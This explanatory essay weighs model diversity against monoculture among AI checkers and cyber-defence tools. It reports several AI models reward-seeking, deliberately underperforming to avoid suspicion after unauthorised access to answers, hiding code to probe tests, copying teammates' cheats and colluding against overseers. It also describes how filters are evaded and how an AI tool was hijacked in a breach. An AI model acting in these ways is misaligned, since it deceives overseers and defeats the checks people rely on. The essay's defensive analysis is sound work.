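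The post *Physics of RL* uses a more detailed toy model to explore when reward-seeking would win that competition. A trick for one kind of task helps only with similar tasks, whereas working out what a grader rewards could help with all of them. Adding more kinds of tasks therefore favours reward-seeking, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that skill gained without thinking about the grader doesn't help a model that does think about it.

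If this is right, developers who each train their models on a wide range of tasks could push them towards the same habit, even if their data and designs differ. Researchers are only starting to test such predictions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

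Models from more than one company show signs of the habit. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Claude Mythos once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. These are mostly signs that models represent their graders. Unlike the o3 experiments, they do not measure how much a model's beliefs about the grader change its behaviour.

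Similar training does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase. One course project on one model cannot overturn the o3 result, but it is some evidence that reward-seeking is not inevitable. The o3 copies also had no safety training, unlike the models that companies release.

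AI checkers can share a habit without sharing a goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that pursue a high score on the current task from models that want influence over how AI is used after training, even if that means less reward. Two checkers that each pursue their own score have no particular reason to help each other. They could still fail together if their graders had overlooked the same problem, because each would have learned that missing it doesn't lower its score. Two checkers that wanted to stay in use might cover for each other to avoid replacement, or might expose each other to be chosen over the other.

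### Borrowing another developer's tests

Developers can also use their differences by testing each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results. Such an exchange adds variety to the tests and testers, though the customer still gets a single model. It fits Reis and La Cava's advice to check a model with different methods from those used to align it. A reward-seeking model has had far more chances to learn what its own developer's graders reward than what another company's graders reward.

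Outside testers have found problems of this kind. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it would face.

Models can still recognise an unfamiliar test as a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead of teaching it through documents, some models recognised a trap. GPT-5.5 concluded that it was being tested and wrote the code that the user would prefer. Passing a rival's tests is still better evidence than passing the developer's own, but a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass both.

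### Can designers keep AI systems from colluding?

A defence in which AI systems check one another fails if the systems cooperate against the people relying on them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) argues that designers can prevent this even if no single system is trustworthy. It lists conditions that help or hinder collusion, and notes that ordinary good engineering already tends to create the conditions that hinder it. The argument comes from an earlier report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

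| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Have several systems propose answers |
| One system refuses to take part | The plot survives | The plot fails | Use several critics, any of which can raise the alarm |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Make proposers and critics compete |
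| Communication | Any system can reach any other | A few narrow channels | Connect only the parts that need it |
| Dealings over time | Repeated, and visible to the others | One decision at a time, hard to observe | Use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier cases |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Patchy | Train each system only on what its task requires |

Using models from different developers mainly changes the row on similarity. A defender could set up the conditions in most of the other rows with copies of a single model.

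Suppose a plot works only if 20 systems all keep quiet, and each would do so 90% of the time. If they decide independently, all 20 keep quiet only 12% of the time. If a shared cause determines all their decisions on 40% of occasions, as in the earlier example of correlated checkers, the figure rises to 43%. Copies of one model could be worse still, since each can expect, without communicating, that the others will decide as it does.

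Critics reply that sufficiently capable systems would not decide independently, wherever they came from, and would not need similar aims to collude. Two systems that want quite different things may both prefer an even chance of getting their way to the certainty that people stay in control. If each can predict the other well enough, both can adopt the policy of cooperating with anyone who would do the same. People would be excluded from this cooperation because they cannot predict the systems nearly as well. On this view, a designer who sets systems against each other is relying on none of them finding a way around an arrangement they all dislike.

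The disagreement can be put as a simple inequality. Let *V* be what a successful plot is worth to one system, *R* what it gains by reporting the plot, and *s* the chance that all the others go along. If a failed plot is worth nothing, the system does better to report when

R > s · V

If *s* is 12%, a reward worth about an eighth of the plot's value is enough. If every system can be nearly certain of the others, *R* has to be almost as large as *V*, and people may have nothing that valuable to offer a system with ambitious goals. Diversity helps to the extent that it keeps *s* low. Drexler's limits on communication and shared knowledge serve the same purpose, and they seem more important than who developed each system. A very capable system might predict an unfamiliar one from general principles, but it would struggle to predict one it didn't know existed.

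Drexler also rejects the picture of 20 scheming minds. In the proposed design, some systems suggest plans, people choose among them with help from other systems, and specialised systems carry out and monitor the steps. A model that answers one question and keeps no memory may have no long-term goal that plotting would serve. This argument is stronger for such tools than for today's agents, which work for hours, keep notes and read each other's messages. Some critics also worry that a system built to catch deception has to become good at reasoning about it.

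Several systems may also have to restrain one that goes wrong. A blog post, *"Redundant" AI alignment*, models this by giving each system a capability and letting the others stop a rogue only if their combined strength exceeds the rogue's. Working together has a cost, so *M* systems with capabilities that add up to *X* have a combined strength of

a · X / Mᶜ

The exponent *c* is 0 if cooperation is perfect and 1 if it is useless, and *a* is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching. Suppose *a* is 1, a rogue system has a capability of 10, and nine others have 2 each. If the nine cooperate perfectly, their combined strength is 18 and they stop the rogue. If *c* is 0.5, their combined strength is only 6 and they fail to stop it.

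Under the post's guesses about the unknown quantities, ten systems of broadly similar capability keep the chance of catastrophe below 15% with 95% confidence, and 200 systems keep it to 1% or less. Once capabilities differ widely, even 200 systems often leave a chance above 10%. The post leaves out collusion and assumes that capabilities are independent. It also exposes a tension with Drexler's design, because the defenders must cooperate well enough to stop a rogue system without being able to collude with it. Cutting the channels between them hinders both cooperation and collusion.

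### Cheating that spreads between agents

No experiment has tested collusion among systems as capable as those in this dispute. A simpler danger is that one agent copies another's bad behaviour, and this is already easy to produce. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions, which in most experiments labelled each one accepted or rejected.

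Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Because of such behaviour, testing agents separately can underestimate how often they cheat together. If two gpt-4.1 agents cheated independently at the 9% rate, both would cheat on 0.8% of tasks. If the second agent saw the first one's work after the system had accepted it, both would cheat on about 7.7%, nearly ten times as often.

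Every OpenAI model tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A buyer therefore cannot assume that any particular developer's models will resist copying cheats.

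None of the experiments mixed different models in the same live team, so they do not show whether doing so would stop the spread. Other results suggest that it would depend on how a resistant model's objection reached its teammates. When an honest agent left a note in the record that it had stopped work, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. A warning in the team chat cut the number from 54 of 84 to 18, but the record in that test did not label the cheat as accepted. When the record did, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning in the chat. A model like Claude Opus 5.5 would keep its own work honest, but its teammates might continue cheating unless it could warn them before the system accepted the first cheat.

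Separating roles had a large effect in one experiment, even without different models. Vaid used gpt-5.6-luna both to write code and to review it. As a reviewer, it approved only one of 172 cheats, which supports Drexler's case for dedicated critics. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record copied it, although nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected.

Limiting communication may help too. In networks of 256 agents where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. One planted cheater was enough to start the cheating spreading. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

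Vaid's agents were imitating each other, which requires much less coordination than collusion. Many cited the earlier acceptance as permission, and they could also see working code in the record. For a team of defenders, the lesson is to keep checkers from reading each other's verdicts before giving their own, and to accept work only after it passes hidden tests, as Vaid recommends.

### An opponent who chooses the case

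An attacker does not need to beat a defence often. Suppose each filter misses 10% of harmful requests and an attacker makes a series of unrelated attempts. The middle row uses the error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured among AI judges.

| Defence | Chance that one attempt gets through | Chance that at least one of ten does | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10% | 65% | 10 |
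| Two filters, correlation 0.39 | 4.5% | 37% | 22 |
| Two filters, unrelated misses | 1% | 10% | 100 |

With unlimited attempts, the attacker eventually succeeds against all three. Diversity delays that success, which is most useful when the operator notices blocked attempts and closes the account. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably need fewer attempts than the table suggests.

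Attacks that succeed against one model may also work on others. In the 2010s, researchers found that images altered to fool one classifier often fooled others that had been trained separately, even with a different architecture or different training images. Other researchers found that combining several weak defences did not produce a strong one, because an attacker who accounted for the whole combination could still beat it. Two defences that each stop ordinary attacks can therefore share a weakness that a random sample of attacks would not reveal.

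Later work on language models suggests that the overlap is large but incomplete. Even the models that Chang and colleagues pretrained separately on different data shared 59% of their reliable failures. If an attacker has three requests that reliably beat one model, and each has an independent 59% chance of beating a second, the chance that at least one beats both is 93%. The real figure would be lower because requests of the same type tend to succeed or fail together, but a moderate difference between models still helps little against someone with several attacks to choose from.

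A checker that works differently can add more protection. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a separate guard model stopped most attacks of a type that had defeated a classifier reading the protected model's internal activity. The guard model did worse against another type, so a defender would have to test each combination of checkers against attacks aimed at it.

Variety within one defence also doesn't prevent monoculture if every company buys the same pair of filters. An attack that beats the pair at one company will work at all the others. If companies use different pairs, each may be no harder to attack, but an attacker who beats one has to redo at least some of the work for the next.

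## What does diversity cost in capability, money and complexity?

A defender who already uses the best model can only add a different model by accepting a weaker one. The weaker model can still be a better addition than a second copy of the best model if it catches more of what the best model misses. But it also adds false alarms, upkeep and another system that an attacker could break into.

### A second copy or a different model?

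Suppose a strong model misses 10% of harmful cases, and a defender can add either a second copy of it or a different model that misses 20%. For checkers with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and an error correlation of *r*, the earlier formula for double misses becomes

m₁ · m₂ + r · √(m₁ · (1 − m₁) · m₂ · (1 − m₂))

Two copies of a model do not make exactly the same mistakes, because a language model's output is partly random. The table uses an assumed error correlation of 0.8 between copies, near the middle of the range that Yang and colleagues measured when they asked one model the same question several times.

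| Second checker | Its own miss rate | Error correlation with the first | Missed by both | Share of the first model's misses that it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | 10% | 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| Different model | 20% | 0.3 | 5.6% | 44% |
| Different model | 20% | 0.6 | 9.2% | 8% |

With the different model, the formula gives 0.02 + 0.12 · *r*, which equals the copy's 8.2% when *r* is about 0.52. The different model is the better choice when *r* is lower. More simply, a copy catches 18% of the cases the first model missed (last column), so any model that catches more is a better addition. A defender who has kept the harmful cases that got past the first model can measure this directly.

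The break-even correlation falls as the second model gets worse. It is 0.38 for a model that misses 30% of harmful cases and 0.21 for one that misses half. Kohli's nine judges had a mean correlation of 0.39. At that level, a different model would be the better choice if it missed 20% of harmful cases, but not if it missed 30%.

Buying more copies of the strong model is a poor substitute for adding a model that fails on different cases. Under the two assumptions used earlier for larger panels, either 5.5% or 8.0% of harmful cases would get past all ten copies of the strong model. Adding one different model with a correlation of 0.3 does about as well as adding nine copies, or better.

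The different model's advantage looks smaller once false alarms are counted. Suppose the strong model wrongly flags 5% of safe cases and the different one 10%, with the same correlations as for misses. If either checker can block a case, two copies of the strong model wrongly block about 6% of safe cases, while the mixed pair, at a correlation of 0.3, wrongly blocks 12.5%. When one case in 100 is harmful, the mixed pair raises about 250 more false alarms for each extra harmful case it catches. A fair test would make the strong model stricter until it also blocked 12.5% of safe cases, then compare the misses. The strong model alone might catch as many harmful cases as the mixed pair.

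### How far behind is the second-best model?

The gap depends on the task. In Echo's search for software flaws, the open-weight GLM-5.3 found issues that the other two models missed, but Mitchell reports that it was the least reliable at judging which flaws an attacker could exploit. It therefore seems to lag further behind in judging flaws than in finding them. A defender could use this cheap model to search and leave the judging to a stronger model or a test.

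Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, gives another reason to run a weaker model. If an attacker and a defender search with different models, the defender may miss the flaw the attacker is about to use. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a defender who runs it learns something about what attackers are likely to find.

### Small models and flaws that a frontier model found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether small, cheap models could recognise two of the best-known of these flaws. Fort works at AISLE, which sells a system that uses models from several companies to find and repair flaws, so the company has an interest in showing that no single model is essential.

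The first flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, is a common type. A function copies data from a network message into a space that may be too small to hold it. The second, which had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, is much subtler. The code fails to check a lower limit, and very large numbers wrap round to negative ones, so a carefully chosen value can meet two conditions that should be impossible to meet together. Fort gave each model only the flawed function and some background. Fort later tested the repaired FreeBSD function three times with each of six models.

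| Model | FreeBSD flaw | Runs that wrongly flagged the repaired code | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Found | 0 of 3 | Explained in full |
| Kimi K2 | Found | 3 of 3 | Explained in part |
| DeepSeek R1 | Found | 3 of 3 | Dismissed the wrap-round |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Found | 3 of 3 | Missed |
| Codestral | Found | 2 of 3 | Missed |
| Qwen3 32B | Found | 1 of 3 | Called the code secure |

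A weaker model was good enough to find the FreeBSD flaw, and two other small models found it too. The cheapest of the eight models cost $0.11 per million tokens (the pieces of words that models process). The OpenBSD flaw required a chain of reasoning that most of these models couldn't follow. Only GPT-OSS-120B got both flaws right and recognised the repair every time.

In a third test, Fort showed more than 25 models a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but happens to discard the dangerous input. Reversing the usual ranking, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek R1 traced the input correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most versions of GPT-5.4 did not. This is one short example, but it shows that a generally stronger model can fail on a case that a weaker one handles.

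*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that sceptics of Mythos cited Fort's results widely. It objects that the models had detailed hints about where to look and what to look for. Fort acknowledges that the tests did not require models to find a flaw in a whole program, and that the prompts probably encouraged them to report a flaw. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, repeated the exercise with larger models and fewer hints. It gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and ran each model eight times. This table shows how often they named the right function at all.

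| Model | OpenBSD flaw, runs out of 8 | FreeBSD flaw, runs out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 |

The right function was the model's main finding in only three of these 21 successful runs, and no run explained the flaw completely and correctly. Narrowing the search greatly improved the results. When given only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight runs.

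Together, the two tests suggest that choosing where to look is the harder part of finding flaws, and that a cheap model can do much of the rest if something else narrows the search. Semgrep got better results when a conventional program picked out suspicious code first. Its whole-file results also support using different models, because Qwen did well on one flaw and Opus on the other. But the test covered only those two flaws, and the models are now several releases old.

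Semgrep suggests that running a cheap model repeatedly can make up for its weakness, since ten runs at a tenth of the price cost no more than one run of the expensive model. This works only if the runs differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts, even when given only the function that contained it, so there is little reason to expect a ninth to succeed.

Fort makes a similar argument for coverage, comparing cheap models to a thousand adequate detectives who search everywhere. Such a search would also produce many false reports. Fort's six models wrongly flagged the repaired function in 12 of 18 runs. Ordinary code looks less like a known flaw and would probably cause fewer mistakes, but a model that wrongly flagged only 5% of functions would still produce 500 false reports on a program with 10,000 functions. Fort accepts this and relies on the rest of the system to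 remove the false reports, which shifts cost from running the models to checking their output.

### More attempts by the best model

Instead of adding a second model, a defender could also spend the same money on extra attempts by the first. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared these options for writing answers. In a mixture of agents, several models answer the same question and another model combines their answers. The researchers tested six open-weight models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one that GPT-4 wrote.

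| Source of the answers | Preferred to GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|
| Best model, one answer | 53.1% |
| Each of the other five, one answer | 25.4% to 43.9% |
| Mixture of all six | 59.1% |
| Six answers from the best model, combined | 65.7% |

Combining outputs from six different models gave better results than using the best model alone, but combining repeated outputs from the best model did better still. The other five models were much weaker, so including them lowered the quality of the outputs the combining model received.

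A second experiment used three small specialist models, one each for general knowledge, code and mathematics. In every subject, six answers from the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures that the researchers tried. When the researchers assumed that nobody knew which specialist suited each question, six answers from the best all-round model averaged 59.7%, and the two best mixtures averaged 59.9% and 60.0%. Most of the advantage of using one model came from knowing which one to use, and a defender facing a new kind of attack often won't know.

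Li, Lin and colleagues also estimated that diversity improved results less than accuracy did, using about 70 combinations of models and settings for each subject. An increase of one standard deviation in the models' average accuracy raised the combined result by 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The same increase in the diversity of their answers, with average accuracy unchanged, raised it by 1.4 to 2.8 points. In another test, they combined 30 answers from one model. Adding a second model of equal ability raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding one that scored 5% lower reduced it by more than 1.5%.

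These models are old and mostly small, and the task was to write one good answer. A poor draft can spoil a combined answer, but when any single checker can block, a weak one cannot cancel another's alarm. The findings apply more directly to defenders who merge several opinions into one report or take a majority vote, where Kohli's best judge also did about as well as the panel or better.

### Keeping several models running

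Connecting a second supplier's model is fairly easy. Five of the seven finalists in DARPA's contest used the same software library, LiteLLM, to send requests to different companies' models, according to Zhang and colleagues. But the library is then a shared component, and a fault in it could cut off every model at once.

Coordinating many parts takes much more work. The Shellphish team built its own platform to start its 53 components and pass information between them. The Fuzzing Brain team found just as many flaws with 23 strategies written as separate scripts that hardly depended on one another. Variety therefore doesn't have to make a system complicated. But crashes and full disks decided much of the contest's result, and every connection between components added another possible failure.

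Each model also needs its own instructions, its own threshold for raising an alarm and a new round of tests whenever its developer changes it. If each developer updates its model four times a year, a panel of three needs twelve rounds of tests a year, compared with four for a single model. The defender should also check after each update whether the models still fail on different cases. A panel of three has three pairs of models to compare, and a panel of five has ten.

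Disagreements take people's time to settle. In the first example, the two copies disagree on about 2% of safe cases, and the mixed pair (at a correlation of 0.3) on about 10%. If a person needs two minutes to settle each disagreement, 10,000 safe cases require about 6 hours of work with the copies and 34 with the mixed pair.

Outages add up in the same way. If each of three services is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, at least one will be unavailable about 3% of the time. The operator has to decide in advance whether to stop everything until the third returns or carry on with two checkers, which gives an attacker a reason to cause outages.

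### Agents that leave the checking to others

Dividing a task among several agents can make each of them less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight programmers. All agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, so the experiment shows a drawback of teamwork but doesn't test whether mixing models would reduce or worsen it.

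In one task, the agents built a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in this scenario if missed. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose. Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two less capable models.

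The pattern changed in a second task, recommending news articles that would attract many readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A defender therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to assume that a problem is somebody else's job. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they were less likely to notice that it would miss patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The same behaviours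 explained much less of the gap in the news task.

Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required, and one agent took charge of the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents.

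A panel of checkers that each judge the whole case separately is less exposed to this problem than a team that divides a job into parts. But checkers told about each other might still become less careful, and a small decline would cancel the benefit of a second copy. Two copies with a correlation of 0.8 do no better than one careful model if each one's miss rate rises from 10% to just over 12%. The mixed pair with a correlation of 0.3 would still do slightly better than the strong model alone even if both its miss rates rose by half.

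### One more way in

An AI tool inside an organisation can also become a route for an attack. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, after months of preparation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that a Binance engineer looking for a new job downloaded a coding test containing malware from a fake employer. On 20 October, the attackers used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to empty the exchange's wallets.

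In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says that the use of the victim's own AI tool was the only new element and that no other step needed a model. Neither article describes the tool as part of Binance's defences, but the risk also applies to defensive systems, because a model that inspects code or monitors staff computers usually needs wide access to them.

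Diversity can raise the risk that an attacker gains control of at least one AI tool. Suppose an organisation runs five tools, each with a 1% chance of being hijacked in a given year. If the tools are identical and are always hijacked together, the risk is 1%. If they are so different that their weaknesses are unrelated, it is nearly 5%. Five different tools are much less likely to all be hijacked at once, but this helps little if a single hijacked tool can reach the wallets.

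The defender can limit the damage by letting each checker read only what it must judge and do nothing but raise an alarm. If any single alarm blocks a case, a hijacked checker restricted this way can still hold up harmless work and hide its own findings, but it cannot stop the other checkers from raising alarms.

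## Why do defenders converge on the strongest single model?

Defenders converge on the strongest model because each gains by using it, while much of the harm from everyone using it falls on others. A company choosing a model thinks about the attacks it would miss, but has little reason to care whether thousands of other organisations would miss the same attack on the same day.

### Two firms and one ranking

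Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that such choices can leave everyone worse off even without an attack or any other shock. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a ranking from a single vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms use it they share its errors, whereas their own evaluators err independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

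Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two worth nothing to either firm. A firm's own evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, and the vendor does so 60% of the time. When either gets this wrong, the excellent candidate is equally likely to rank second or last. The table gives the chance of hiring that person.

| Rankings used | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
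|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.3% |
| Firm 1 uses the vendor's, Firm 2 its own | 47.5% | 37.5% | 85.0% |
| Both use the vendor's | 40.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Firm 1 does better with the vendor's ranking whatever Firm 2 does. Its chance rises from 40.6% to 47.5% if Firm 2 uses its own evaluator, and from 37.5% to 40% if Firm 2 uses the vendor's ranking too. The same is true for Firm 2, so both choose the vendor and end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

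The loss comes from cases where the first firm overlooks the excellent candidate. A second firm with its own evaluator then has a 62.5% chance of hiring that person, because it makes a fresh assessment. If it uses the vendor's ranking, its chance is only 50%, because that ranking has already put a weaker candidate first.

This happens only when the vendor is a little better than the firms' own evaluators. In the example, both firms choose the vendor and end up worse off if the vendor's accuracy is between about 56% and 62.5%. Below that range, only one firm uses the vendor. Above it, both use the vendor and gain.

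Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some shared ranking always has this effect, however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, if two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

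The losses can be small. In one example with three candidates, the hires were worth about 4% less when both firms used the shared ranking. In another, with three firms, each firm's result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why users converge than for estimating how much they lose by doing so.

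### Which assumptions hold for defence

Firms compete for candidates, but a bank that blocks an attack does not prevent a hospital from blocking it too. So the second condition usually fails for ordinary attacks on separate networks, and everyone gets the best average result by using the best model. Criminals who look for the easiest target are an exception, because a better defence at one organisation sends more attacks to others. This gives each organisation another reason to want the strongest model.

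Searching for flaws in shared software is closer to the hiring model. Suppose two organisations search the same open-source library, and the strongest model finds 30% of the flaws while a second model finds 25%. If both organisations use the strongest model, with an error correlation of 0.8 between runs, together they find 34%. If one switches to the second model and the correlation is 0.3, they find 42%. An organisation that counts only its own findings will still choose the strongest model, but one that knew which model the other was running, and benefited from the other's repairs, would choose the second.

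Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the firms' own evaluators err independently. Most defenders cannot build their own model, so their alternative is another company's model, which shares some of the same weaknesses. They therefore have less to gain by choosing differently than the firms in the example do.

The most important difference is that the hiring model has no attacker. Suppose that 100 organisations use the best model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that someone finds a way round it and attacks them all. Four other models, with unrelated weaknesses, each carry a 1.2% chance. If 25 organisations used each of those four, the average number of victims would rise from 1 to 1.2 a year, but an attack on one model would hit 25 organisations instead of 100. That could be worthwhile if specialists could help only 25 victims at once. No single organisation would choose to switch,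 because its own risk would rise from 1% to 1.2%.

### Does it pay to be different?

Raghavan's *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) describes a pressure toward diversity. It models producers who use AI to compete with one another, where an answer is worth less if others give it too. Stronger competition makes the producers more varied, though still less varied than would be best for everyone. An AI model that does best when tested alone may also do worse against rivals. Raghavan tested the theory by having language models play Scattergories, a word game that rewards answers that are both correct and unique.

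In a hypothetical round with two possible answers, the judges accept the obvious one 90% of the time and the unusual one 60% of the time, but players who give the same answer score nothing. If two players choose at random, with odds that neither can gain by changing, each gives the obvious answer 60% of the time. With six players, the figure is 52%.

Some defenders are rewarded for finding what others miss. Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws usually pay only the first person to report each one, so a flaw-hunter gains by using a model that finds flaws other models don't. Firms that sell security tools can also advertise discoveries that nobody else made. But an organisation protecting its own network gains nothing extra from blocking an attack that others let through.

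It might gain from being a less familiar target. Attackers have most to gain from studying the defence that most organisations use. Suppose the popular model misses 10% of ordinary attacks and a rarer one misses 12%. If attackers' preparation adds *x* percentage points to the popular model's miss rate, and 59% of that increase carries over to the rarer model, the rarer model is better when

0.41 · x > 2

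or when *x* is above about 4.9 points. The 59% comes from Chang and colleagues' tests of separately pretrained models and is only a rough guide to real attacks. This reward also shrinks as more organisations adopt the rarer model. It gives little protection against an attacker who has chosen a particular organisation and can test attacks on whatever it uses.

### Blame, habit and bundles

After a breach, a security manager who chose a weaker model for the sake of variety has to explain that decision, even if it was sensible, while one who bought the leading model has an easy answer. The fear of liability has some basis in law. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A court could reason similarly about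 a company that ignored a much better defensive model. But the law generally requires reasonable care, not the best tool available. The liability argument is also mainly a reason not to replace the strongest model, and does not count against adding a second.

Staff also get used to one model. They learn which of its warnings to trust, and they write instructions and set alarm thresholds to suit it. A new supplier has to offer enough to make up for redoing that work, as well as for having a weaker model.

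Often the customer does not choose the model. OpenAI invites security companies to build its models into their products or use them in services they run for clients. A customer could buy email screening from one company and network monitoring from another, and have the same model behind both. Similarly, developers built most of the safety classifiers described earlier on two families of models.

### Early access to one laboratory's best model

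In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders its Claude Mythos Preview model before the public could use it. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. They also included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose security products protect many other organisations. Carvão (2026) reports in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* that Anthropic backed the project with $100 million in usage credits, which would be about $2 million each if divided equally among the first 50 or so partners.

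The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members. RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Samsung and Okta among them, along with organisations in power, water and healthcare. That month, Anthropic promised to offer Mythos-class models to all its customers within weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026). By November, the security company Echo was comparing three models, including a later version, Mythos 5.1.

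OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. In April, OpenAI began expanding it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The company also released a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (Tarre, 2026) puts the accompanying credits at $10 million. Microsoft gets OpenAI's most capable models for security work, and its security team helps protect OpenAI in return, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models*. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced the expansion of another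 programme, Daybreak, which puts the models into products defenders already use.

These programmes let defenders repair flaws before attackers can get comparable models, but they also make one company's model the easiest choice. A partner with free credits for Mythos and staff trained to use it must spend extra money and effort to repeat a search with another model. If hundreds of important organisations search their software with the same model, the remaining flaws will tend to be the kinds that model misses.

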